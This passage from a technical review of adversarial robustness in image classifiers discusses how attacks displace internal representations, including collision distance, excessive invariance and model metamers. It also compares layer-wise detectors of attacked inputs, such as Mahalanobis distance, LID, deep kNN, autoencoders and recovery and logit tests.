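The network with the smaller deviation can therefore be the less safe one. Suppose an attack moves an image's representation by 1.5 in network A, where the tolerance is 2, and by 1.0 in network B, where the tolerance is 0.8. B has the smaller deviation, but it exceeds B's tolerance, so only B's prediction can flip. If the representations of clean images are 10 apart on average in both networks, the normalised deviations are 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, so B's is still smaller.

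The inequality also applies only to the measured displacement. An attack that moves the representation by less than the tolerance has failed, but the predicted label already shows that. A guarantee against every attack within a budget needs an upper limit on the displacement those attacks could cause. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves that the robustness of a representation constrains the robustness of a linear classifier built on it, however the representation was trained.

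A small displacement at an earlier layer gives no useful guarantee, because later layers can stretch it into a large one. If the tolerance just before the logits is 2 and the layers in between can stretch a difference by a factor of up to 57.7, as in the earlier ten-layer example, only displacements below about 0.035 are certain to be harmless. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* and Cianfarani and colleagues both report attacks that caused errors even though the representations at most layers stayed similar to the clean ones.

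A large deviation doesn't always mean that a network is vulnerable, either. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* considers an attacker who can move a representation any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. This attacker can defeat any classifier that must label every input, but a classifier that may abstain on unusual inputs can withstand the attack if the classes are reasonably well separated. Intuitively, in a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random line through the cluster of cat representations rarely passes near the dog cluster, so a displaced cat usually ends up far from every class, where the classifier can abstain.

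### Do accuracy and deviation rank defences in opposite ways?

Ismalej and colleagues report that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on robust accuracy and on the stability of representations. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits. Three had ordinary training and 45 had adversarial training, with three random starting points for each combination of three attacks and five budgets. The attacks, all single-step, were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an $L_\infty$ attack that changes only the most sensitive pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, and an $L_2$ attack that scales the gradient to length $\varepsilon$.

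They scored accuracy by the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The networks trained against the $L_\infty$ attack had the smallest gap and so looked the most robust. But the same networks had the largest normalised deviation and the lowest neighbourhood recovery, and the MMD results were similar. Their average normalised deviation was 0.095 at the middle budget and 0.153 at the next larger one, with recovery rates of 77% and 55%. The FGSM-trained networks had the smallest deviation and the highest recovery.

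These two rankings come from different tests. For accuracy, each network was tested only on the attack it was trained against. For the geometric measures, every network was tested on all three attacks. The attacks differed greatly in strength. At the largest budget, FGSM and the $L_\infty$ attack both had a nominal $\varepsilon$ of 32/255, but FGSM changed the images by 2.63 on average in the $L_2$ norm and the $L_\infty$ attack by only 0.64. The $L_\infty$-trained networks therefore had the easiest accuracy test.

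Ismalej and colleagues also give the accuracy gap for every combination of training and attack. At the largest budget, the gaps were:

| Training | FGSM attack | $L_2$ attack | $L_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.856 | 0.801 | 0.380 |
| Against FGSM | 0.326 | 0.470 | 0.102 |
| Against $L_2$ | 0.412 | 0.398 | 0.139 |
| Against $L_\infty$ | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.173 |

The accuracy ranking is based on the gaps on each network's own attack, which are 0.326, 0.398 and 0.173. But the $L_\infty$-trained networks have the largest gap of the three defences in every column, and also at the next two budgets down. Under the FGSM attack, the FGSM-trained networks had a smaller gap than the $L_\infty$-trained networks (0.326 against 0.721) and a smaller normalised deviation (0.206 against 0.300). Averaged over the three attacks, the gaps are 0.30 for FGSM training, 0.32 for $L_2$ and 0.52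 for $L_\infty$, which ranks the defences in the same order as the deviations do.

Ismalej and colleagues attribute the apparent success of the $L_\infty$ defence to differences in strength between the attacks. They argue that geometric measures allow a fairer comparison because they involve testing every network against every attack. But accuracy can also be measured for every network against every attack, as their own table shows. The reversal is a good reason not to score a defence only on the attack used to train it, but it isn't evidence that accuracy and deviation conflict.

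Deviation and the accuracy gap still disagree somewhat when the attack is the same. Under the strongest FGSM attack, $L_\infty$ training reduced the accuracy gap by only 16% compared with ordinary networks, but reduced the deviation by 28%. FGSM training reduced the gap by 62% and the deviation by 50%. Margins are a likely explanation, because a deviation can shrink by a quarter and still exceed most images' tolerance, in which case most predictions still flip.

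The ranking of the two better defences also depends on how accuracy is scored. The FGSM-trained networks had the smaller average gap, but the $L_2$-trained ones classified slightly more attacked images correctly, 58% against 56% on average. The FGSM-trained networks had lost some accuracy on clean images, which makes the gap smaller. With only three networks of each kind, a difference of two percentage points may be due to chance.

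Across all 45 combinations of defence, budget and attack, the deviation was never larger in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones. In these networks, a smaller deviation broadly went with greater robustness. It is unclear whether this holds more widely, because the networks were small, the attacks took one step, and the main measurements came from a single layer.

### How far must two inputs move to become identical?

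A layer can weaken a network by erasing the differences between classes. If an altered cat and an altered dog produce exactly the same representation, no later layer can tell them apart. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, turned this into a measure of robustness for each layer. For two inputs $u$ and $v$ from different classes, and a function $f$ that covers the network up to that layer, they calculate

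$$\varepsilon^*_f(u,v)=\min_{f(\tilde u)=f(\tilde v)}\max\big(\|u-\tilde u\|,\ \|v-\tilde v\|\big).$$

This collision distance is the smallest budget that lets an attacker alter both inputs so that their representations coincide. At the input layer, the attacker has to move both images to their midpoint, so the collision distance is half the distance between them.

A layer that discards information reduces the perturbation needed to make two inputs collide. Suppose two inputs differ by (6, 8), so they are 10 apart and their collision distance is 5. If a layer passes on only the first number, the attacker only has to remove a difference of 6, and the collision distance falls to 3.

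ReLU also discards information. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of two inputs, (1, 4) and (9, −5), to a pair of ReLU units. The collision distance is about 6.02 before the ReLU. It drops to 5 after the ReLU because the attacker can move the first input to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), and ReLU turns both into (4, 0).

#### From collisions to a limit on accuracy

To get a result for a whole dataset, Bhagoji and colleagues build a conflict graph, which links every two images from different classes whose collision distance is within the budget. No classifier that uses these features can be right about both images in a linked pair under attack. For example, if a dataset has 100 images in each of two classes and 20 linked pairs that share no images, the classifier must get at least 20 of the 200 images wrong. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 90%, whatever the later layers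 compute.

The collision that needs the smallest perturbation is easy to find for a linear layer but hard after several ReLU layers. Bhagoji and colleagues search one linear piece of the network at a time, and move to a neighbouring piece when that could reduce the perturbation. The search may miss some collisions, so the true minimum error may be higher than their figure. They also tried a modified version of a standard gradient attack, which found far fewer collisions.

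They applied the method to small networks that separated two classes of handwritten digits or clothing. In fully connected networks, the lowest achievable loss rose at the first linear layer, which had fewer outputs than the image had pixels, and rose considerably more at the first ReLU. The second linear layer added little. Narrower networks did worse. Linear convolutional layers didn't raise the lowest achievable loss, because they produced more numbers than they received. Features from adversarially trained networks were generally more robust than features from ordinary ones, but training with a larger budget didn't always help.

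Paired deviation measures how far one attack moved the representation of one image, while collision distance indicates whether any later layers could still separate two images after the worst permitted attack. Rescaling a layer changes its raw paired deviation but not which pairs of inputs collide.

#### When a layer loses nothing

This independence from later layers is also the framework's weakness. An injective layer, which never gives two different inputs the same output, creates no new collisions, so the framework counts it as perfectly robust however badly it arranges its features. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) points out that the framework therefore attributes every weakness to the layers that reduce dimension. The middle layers of convolutional networks usually have many more activations than the image has pixels, so the method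 gives no information about these layers.

Wang and Cullina's amendment adds a random linear projection, which reduces the layer's activations to fewer dimensions before the search for collisions. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, of which only the first distinguishes cats from dogs. A cat at (0, 0) and a dog at (6, 0) have a collision distance of 3. If the layer multiplies the second number by 100, it loses no information, and the distance is still 3. Suppose a projection then adds the two numbers, reducing the output to one dimension. The collision distance is now about 2.1 without the multiplication but only 0.03 with it, because a tiny change in the irrelevant number can cancel the difference between the animals. The projection can therefore reveal that the layer amplifies a harmful direction.

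Later theoretical work also treats lost information as a cause of vulnerability. *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a network's robustness can be as little as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values, that is about 1/55.

### When a network should have responded

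A network that ignores its input gives every image the same representation. Its paired deviation is 0 under any attack, which is the best possible score, but its accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. Its collision distance is also 0, the worst possible score on that measure.

Normalising the deviation reveals when a network gives every image the same representation, because the deviation and the average distance between clean representations are both 0, so their ratio is undefined. It doesn't reveal when a network responds only to something irrelevant. Suppose a network's representation is just the average brightness of the picture. A perturbation with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can change this average by at most 0.031. If clean photographs typically differ by 0.2 in brightness, the normalised deviation can't exceed about 0.16. The network therefore looks stable even though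 brightness alone is a poor guide to whether a picture shows a cat.

#### Excessive invariance

Accurate networks can have a subtler version of this problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards to recover the exact input image from its final representation. The classifier uses 1,000 numbers in that representation as logits and ignores the rest. Its error rate was 29.5%, about the same as a ResNet-18's.

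Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits from one photograph with the remaining output values from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. The deviation at the logits was zero even though the picture's content had changed completely. A gradient search produced the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152, though the match was only approximate.

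They trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that bears on it. If water were enough to identify every ship in the training photographs, a network could ignore the ship. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and training the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the class into the logits.

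Small changes can also alter what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits so that people saw a different digit, while keeping the changes within an attack budget. Their automated method finds a similar image of a different digit, lines it up with the original, and moves the original towards it. They also edited 50 digits by hand for each type of budget. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits.

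They tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that its robust accuracy was at least 87% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4. On 100 automatically altered digits within that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people chose only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, the labels matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. The network made these errors because it kept the original label when people saw a different digit.

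Adversarial training made a network more likely to miss changes that altered people's answers. On digits altered within a budget of 0.3 so that people labeled them differently, an undefended network matched the new labels 33% of the time. A network trained with projected gradient descent at the same budget never matched them. Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the norm, which measures the size of a change but not its meaning. They prove that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

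These budgets are about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The true label should stay the same at 8/255, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary robustness tests are invalid. It also doesn't show that adversarially trained networks have the same fault in their hidden layers. Tramèr and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard, in adversarially trained networks, to produce two inputs that people would label differently but that had nearly the same logits. Both findings can be true, because a representation can move a long way without crossing a decision boundary. When that happens, the deviation may reflect a change of meaning even though the predicted label stays the same.

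#### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a more general test for unwanted invariance. They started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a real photograph, and they called the result a model metamer. If the match is close, all the later layers match too, so the network assigns the metamer the same class as the photograph. People then tried to sort the metamers into 16 categories.

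For ten standard image networks, people were worse at recognising metamers from later layers, and were close to chance on those from the last layers. Many of these images looked like noise to people, but the networks still classified them as accurately as the photographs. Speech networks and image networks trained without labels gave the same result. The paired deviation at a late layer can therefore be close to zero even when one image is a picture of a cat and the other looks like static.

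Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training on random perturbations of the same size didn't. Even so, people could not fully recognise the late-layer metamers of any network. A more robust network also didn't necessarily have more recognisable metamers. Across all the image networks in the main experiments, robustness and recognisability were strongly correlated (0.73), but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

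Other networks were also poor at recognising the metamers that people found unrecognisable, which suggests that each network has invariances of its own. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Late-layer metamers made for one network were again unrecognisable, but images made to match several networks at once could look natural.

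The kind of metamer found also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of standard networks are hard for other networks to recognise. But its own gradient-free search found images that differed more from the original photograph and that other networks recognised far more often. A metamer that looks like noise therefore shows that a network has at least one strange invariance, but not that most of its invariances are strange.

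### What does deviation add to robust accuracy?

Deviation can separate networks that have the same robust accuracy. The most useful version for this purpose is the share of the margin that an attack uses up:

$$r=\max_q\frac{-(w_p-w_q)\cdot\Delta}{m_q},$$

where $m_q$ is the clean margin over class $q$. The prediction flips when $r$ exceeds 1. Suppose two networks each classify 50% of attacked images correctly. Among those images, the median $r$ is 0.2 in one network and 0.9 in the other. The second network is probably much closer to further errors, so a slightly larger budget or a better attack may well reduce its accuracy more. The ordinary paired deviation can't show this, because it includes movement in directions that have no effect on the margin.

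At earlier layers, a deviation profile can help a researcher find where an attack starts to have a large effect and which part of the network a defence has changed. Two defences can have the same robust accuracy even though one reduced the displacement throughout the network and the other only widened the margins at the end. This difference matters to anyone who plans to reuse the early layers for another task.

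None of these scores can replace a search for errors. A weak attack can produce small deviations and high accuracy even when a network is not robust, so researchers should measure both under the strongest attacks available, using the same attacks for every network. They also need correct labels, because a deviation score doesn't measure whether the clean prediction was right.

A further control tests for excessive invariance by measuring how far the representation moves under edits that change the class, such as redrawing a 3 as a 5, with the same pixel budget as the attack. These edits should move the representation much further than changes that preserve the digit's identity. If it barely moves for either, its low deviation under attack indicates insensitivity rather than robustness.

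## How can a modified input be detected without its clean original?

Without the clean original, an operator can't calculate an image's paired deviation. Some detectors instead compare the image with a population of clean images. Others check whether the image's representations at different layers are consistent with each other, or compare the image with an altered copy of itself. In all the tests described here, the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who also targets the detector is harder to catch.

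### Distance from clean data

#### Mahalanobis distance

Representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the straight-line distance from a class's average is a poor guide to how unusual an input is. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this, and Kimin Lee and colleagues built a detector on it in 2018. For each class $c$, they average the clean training representations at a layer to get a mean $\mu_c$. They then calculate one covariance matrix for all the classes, which records how the activations vary around their class means:

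$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}\big)^\top.$$

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance of a new input is its scaled distance from the nearest class mean:

$$M(x)=\min_c\sqrt{\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)}.$$

In a layer with one activation, this is the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest mean.

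With two activations, correlation matters too. Suppose cats have a mean of (0, 0) and dogs a mean of (10, 10). Within each class, both activations have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Inputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the cat mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are $\sqrt{0.2/0.19} \approx 1.03$ and $\sqrt{3.8/0.19} \approx 4.47$. The second input is suspicious because one activation rose while the other fell, which clean images rarely do.

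Like other population comparisons, this one misses an attack that moves a cat to the dog mean. Measuring the distance from the predicted class at an earlier layer can help, because the image's representation there sometimes still resembles its original class, as in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiment. If the network predicts "dog" but the image is still at (1, 1) in a middle layer, it is 1.03 from the cats and 9.23 from the dogs.

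Lee and colleagues calculate the distance at several layers and combine the results with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each layer. The regression needs attacked images as well as clean ones to learn these weights. The covariance matrix can also require a lot of memory and computation. A layer with 512 activations needs a matrix with 262,144 entries, and one with 65,536 activations would need more than four billion. The matrix has no inverse unless there are more images than activations, so researchers usually pool the feature grids first.

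Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, avoid the matrix altogether. They pick 50 activations at random from the last layers and average them into one number, which they call a fingerprint. For each class, they record the mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of each fingerprint on clean images. For a new image with fingerprints $F_j$, the simplest version of their score adds up

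$$\sum_j\frac{(F_j-m_j)^2}{2s_j^2},$$

plus a term that depends only on the predicted class. This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the predicted class if the fingerprints are uncorrelated.

Fisher and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with 20 fingerprints per image, against an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). At a false-positive rate of 1%, the version that modelled only the fingerprints of clean images caught 94.0% of attacked images in Inception v3 and 93.6% in a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. A second version also modelled the fingerprints of attacked images, using 400 of them per class, and caught 98.7% and 96.9%. Both tests used only clean images whose correct class had a probability of at least 50%, which probably made the task easier, since a deployed system also receives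 clean images that the network is unsure about.

#### Local intrinsic dimensionality

If clean representations lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. If they lie on a flat surface, doubling the radius quadruples the number. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses this rate of growth to estimate how many dimensions the data fill around a point. Let $r_i(x)$ be the distance from an input to its $i$-th nearest clean neighbour at some layer. With $k$ neighbours, the usual estimate is

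$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on a line, give an LID estimate of 1.69. Four at distances of 2, 2.83, 3.46 and 4, as on a flat surface, give 3.38. With so few neighbours, both estimates are above the true values of 1 and 2, but the second is still twice the first. A high LID means the neighbours are all at similar distances. Because the formula uses only ratios of distances, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same factor doesn't change the estimate.

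In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) to detect attacked inputs, on the theory that an attack moves an input away from the low-dimensional region that clean data occupy. Their detector combines LID estimates from several layers using a classifier trained on clean and attacked images.

#### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours, also from 2018, uses the neighbours' labels instead of their distances. At each layer, it finds the $k$ training images closest to the input. For each class $j$, it then adds up the neighbours at all layers that do not belong to that class:

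$$\alpha_j(x)=\sum_{\text{layers}}\#\{\text{neighbours whose label is not } j\}.$$

A separate set of clean images shows how large this count normally is. The p-value of class $j$ is the share of those images whose count for their own correct class is at least $\alpha_j(x)$. The method predicts the class with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the input's credibility. An operator can treat inputs with low credibility as suspicious.

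Suppose the method finds five neighbours at each of three layers. For an attacked image of a cat, the neighbours are five cats at the first layer, four cats and a dog at the second, and five dogs at the third. The number of neighbours with a different label is 6 for cat and 9 for dog. If only 3% of the clean images have a count of 6 or more, the method predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.03. The predicted label is right in this example, but the low credibility signals that something is wrong.

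#### How the older detectors fare

Researchers now use these 2018 methods mainly as baselines. Yun and colleagues tested LID and deep k-nearest neighbours against projected gradient descent (PGD), using a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Deep k-nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.51 on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, and 0.78 on ImageNet. LID's AUROC on ImageNet was 0.98 when its training data included PGD examples and 0.53 when they didn't.

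Yun and colleagues ran these tests to compare the older methods with their own new detector, so better tuning might improve the older methods' results. Deep k-nearest neighbours needs only labelled clean images to compute its p-values, although Yun and colleagues list it as needing adversarial training data. Its AUROCs in their tests are the same whether or not the training data included the tested attack.

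Neighbour searches also require a lot of storage. Yun and colleagues calculate that 40,000 reference vectors of 1,024 numbers each contain about 24 times as many numbers as the ResNet-110 itself. Some detectors also store a graph of which images are neighbours, which can raise the ratio to about 950.

### Layer-wise autoencoders

An operator can train an autoencoder to reproduce clean representations instead of storing them. This small network compresses a representation into a short code and then approximately reconstructs the representation from that code. If trained only on clean representations, it should reconstruct new clean ones well and unusual ones badly.

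In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020) trained one autoencoder at the end of each main block of a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet. Each autoencoder compresses the representation to a code of 64 numbers and yields two scores, the reconstruction error and the code's norm (vector length). Training uses maximum mean discrepancy to push the codes of clean images towards a Gaussian distribution, so an unusual norm is also a warning sign. The reconstruction error was the more informative score.

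A final classifier combines the scores from all the layers. Wójcik and colleagues used an isolation forest when they had only clean data. It looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. When they also had attacked images, they used a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between the two groups, and gave it the full codes. They included clean images with added noise in the normal group, so a detector that flagged every noisy image would have done badly.

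The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. BIM is the basic iterative method, and DeepFool is an attack that searches for the smallest change that moves an input across a decision boundary.

| Detector and its training data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, trained on the tested attack | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
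| Autoencoders, trained on the tested attack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.864 | 0.950 |
| Autoencoders, trained on FGSM | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.708 | 0.882 |
| Autoencoders, clean data only | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.782 | 0.743 |

When training included the tested attack, the autoencoders did better than Mahalanobis distance in 26 of 30 comparisons across two networks, three datasets and five attacks. When both detectors were trained only on FGSM and tested on a different attack, the autoencoders did better in only 8 of 18. Much of their apparent advantage therefore came from fitting the known attack more closely. For BIM and DeepFool, autoencoders trained only on clean inputs did better than those trained on FGSM, although the two versions also used different final classifiers.

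The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, which both stop near the decision boundary, were usually the hardest to detect. Wójcik and colleagues found that PGD became easier to detect with more steps. A detector tested only on attacks that use their whole budget may therefore look better than it is.

### Are the layers consistent with one another?

An autoencoder checks only one layer, so it can miss a mismatch between layers. Suppose a middle layer and the last hidden layer each have one activation, which is near 0 for cats and near 10 for dogs. An attack leaves a cat's middle-layer activation at 0 but moves its last-layer activation to 10. Both values are normal for their layers, so neither layer's autoencoder flags the input. But a regressor trained to predict the middle-layer activation from the last-layer one predicts 10, while the actual value is 0, which gives a squared error of 100.

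Yun and colleagues base their detector on this kind of mismatch. The detector combines a recovery test for the hidden layers with a logit test for the output.

#### The assumption behind the detector

Their starting point is the assumption that attacks cause a few large shifts. To state it formally, let $A_k$ be the growth factor of the mean squared difference from layer $k$ to layer $k+1$. Let $b_k$ be the limit for harmless changes, which they set at the mean plus three standard deviations of the growth under random crops, flips and noise. The assumption is then

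$$\max_k\frac{A_k}{b_k}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{sum of the } s \text{ largest } A_k}{\text{sum of all } A_k}\ge\rho_s,$$

where $s$ is a small number of steps and $\rho_s$ is a substantial share.

The largest shift came most often late in the network, at the step into the logits, for all four networks tested on CIFAR-10, but at the step from the image to the first block for the two VGG networks tested on ImageNet.

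A detector can't calculate $A_k$ without the clean original, so it has to infer from a single image whether an unusual shift has taken place.

#### The recovery test

For each of $m$ hidden layers, Yun and colleagues train a small regressor $R_k$ to predict the layer's representation $z_k$ from the last hidden representation $z_L$, using only clean images. For a new image, the error at layer $k$ is

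$$e_k=\|z_k-R_k(z_L)\|_2^2.$$

They pass the errors through a softmax to get shares $p_k$ that add up to one. The recovery score is

$$\mathrm{RT}=\left(\ln m+\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right)\ln\left(\frac1m\sum_k e_k\right).$$

The first factor measures concentration. It is 0 if all the errors are equal and close to $\ln m$ if one layer has nearly all the error. The second factor measures the average size of the errors. With three layers, errors of 1, 1 and 10 give a score of about 1.52. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 0, and so do errors of 10, 10 and 10, even though the regressors did much worse in the second case.

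The concentration factor is the part of the score that reflects the few-large-shifts assumption, but it improves detection only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the recovery test's AUROC averaged 0.964 over five attacks. It fell to 0.954 without the concentration factor and to 0.864 without the size factor. Concentration alone carries some information, but the size of the errors already captures most of it.

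Rescaling a layer can also change the score, because it changes that layer's error relative to the others. The formula works best if clean errors are about the same size at every layer, as they roughly were in the ResNet-110.

Yun and colleagues prove a condition under which an attack must raise the error at a layer. Suppose the regressor is never off by more than $\epsilon$ on clean images. The error then rises if the attack moves $z_k$ by more than $2\epsilon$ plus the distance it moves the regressor's prediction. With $\epsilon=0.5$, a shift of 4 in the middle layer guarantees a higher error if the prediction moves by 2, but not if it moves by 3.5. An attack can therefore move a middle layer far without raising the error, provided that the last layer moves to match.

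*Layer regression* works in the opposite direction. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) describes it as scoring the errors made in predicting deeper features from earlier ones. Each deeper layer is an exact function of the earlier layers, so a perfect regressor would make no errors on any input, attacked or clean. The method can work only because the regressor is a simplified approximation that fits clean data better than attacked data. However, even the best regressor makes errors when predicting a middle layer from the final one, because different middle-layer representations can lead to the same final representation.

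#### The logit test

The recovery test doesn't cover the logits because there is no later layer to reconstruct them from. Yun and colleagues therefore compare the image with transformed copies of itself. They make these copies with one to six transformation matrices $W_g$, each of which initially leaves the image unchanged. They then train the matrices on clean images to change the hidden representations as much as possible while barely changing the output.

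For each transformation, let $\Delta z_g$ be the average squared change in the hidden representations. Let $\Delta\ell_g$ be the squared distance between the transformed copy's class probabilities and a vector with 1 for the originally predicted class and 0 for every other class. With $H$ for the entropy of the original probabilities, which is higher when the network is less certain, the score is

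$$\mathrm{LT}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^G\ln\frac{H\,\Delta\ell_g}{\Delta z_g},$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero and logarithms of zero. Suppose a transformation changes the hidden representations by 2 for both a clean and an attacked image. The clean image has $H=0.3$ and $\Delta\ell=0.02$, which gives a score of −5.8. The attacked image has $H=0.6$ and $\Delta\ell=0.5$, which gives −1.9. A high score means that the prediction is unstable even though the hidden representations have changed no more than usual.

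The test depends on the entropy term, even though that term does not measure deviation. Removing it lowered the AUROC against PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.99 to 0.59. Removing the division by $\Delta z_g$ instead lowered the AUROC to 0.65.

#### Combining the two scores

The two scores have different scales, so Yun and colleagues first convert each to a rank among clean images and then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. They square the two values and add them:

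$$\mathrm{RLT}=\mathrm{RT}_{\text{norm}}^2+\mathrm{LT}_{\text{norm}}^2.$$

A recovery score higher than 99% of clean scores has a normal value of 2.33. If the logit score is exactly at the median, its normal value is 0, and the fused score is about 5.4, compared with an average of about 2 for clean images. Because the normal values are squared, an unusually low score raises the total as much as an unusually high one. This may help detect some inputs that the recovery formula handles badly, such as those with large errors spread evenly over the layers.

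Sorting the fused scores of a separate set of clean images gives the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. With 5,000 images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 4,751st lowest score. On 5,000 other clean images, the measured false-positive rate was 5.6%. This calibration is reliable only for inputs that resemble the images used to set the threshold.

#### Results

The table gives AUROCs for the separate and fused scores. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks. One of them, Square, searches at random and needs only the network's output scores, not its gradients.

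| Data and network | Attack | Recovery test | Logit test | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| | AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| | Square | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | FGSM | 0.878 | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| | PGD | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| | AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | FGSM | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
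| | PGD | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 |

The fused score is more consistent than the recovery test, but against Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet, it did worse than either test alone. Its AUROC against PGD was also clearly lower on a vision transformer (0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100) than on the convolutional networks.

The FGSM result on CIFAR-10 is for a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and larger perturbations are easier to detect. At 8/255, with a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 84.8% of FGSM images, 90.5% of Carlini and Wagner images and 99.3% of PGD images. Because it also rejected some clean images, the share of clean images that the system both accepted and classified correctly fell from 92.5% without the detector to 88.7% with it.

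The AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. The fused score's AUROC was 0.9999, but in another test at the same budget, the score detected only 88.9% of the attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 93.9% at a rate of 50%. Those detection rates allow an AUROC of at most about 0.96. The two results must come from different detectors or different sets of images, so the near-perfect figure warrants caution.

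The detector's main advantage is its small size. In the ResNet-110 comparison, it added 1.5 times as many weights as the classifier has, while BEYOND, a competing detector that relies on a large, separately trained image network, added 11.9 times as many. BEYOND's extra size did bring more consistent results, with an AUROC of about 0.99 on CIFAR-10 for every attack tested, including Square.

### Comparing the input with a noisy copy

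Like the logit test, feature squeezing compares an image with an altered copy of itself. Other detectors make the copy by adding random noise. Odds-testing, which Roth and colleagues proposed in 2019, runs 256 noisy copies of each image through the network and measures how the noise changes its features and class scores.

Wójcik and colleagues tested the detector on the same networks as their autoencoders. It did very well against PGD, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.99. But against FGSM its AUROC was below 0.5 in four of six combinations of network and dataset, and as low as 0.38. An AUROC below 0.5 means that, more often than not, the detector rated a clean input as more suspicious than an adversarial one.

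#### Noise strength can reverse the signal

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, show that such a reversal can happen simply because the noise gets stronger. They studied CLIP, a vision-language model that converts images and short texts into vectors in the same space. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the vector closest in direction to the image's. Malik and colleagues measure how far noise moves the image's vector:

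$$\tau(x)=\|F(x)-F(T(x))\|_2,$$

where $F$ is the image encoder and $T$ adds the noise. They call this distance the latent drift.

Images from eight datasets were attacked with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. Under weak noise, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones, an effect known as false stability. Under stronger noise, they drifted much further than clean ones. The same reversal appeared with both uniform and Gaussian noise, on ImageNet, and at attack budgets of 1/255 and 8/255. Attacked images also drifted further under strong changes to the colours or geometry.

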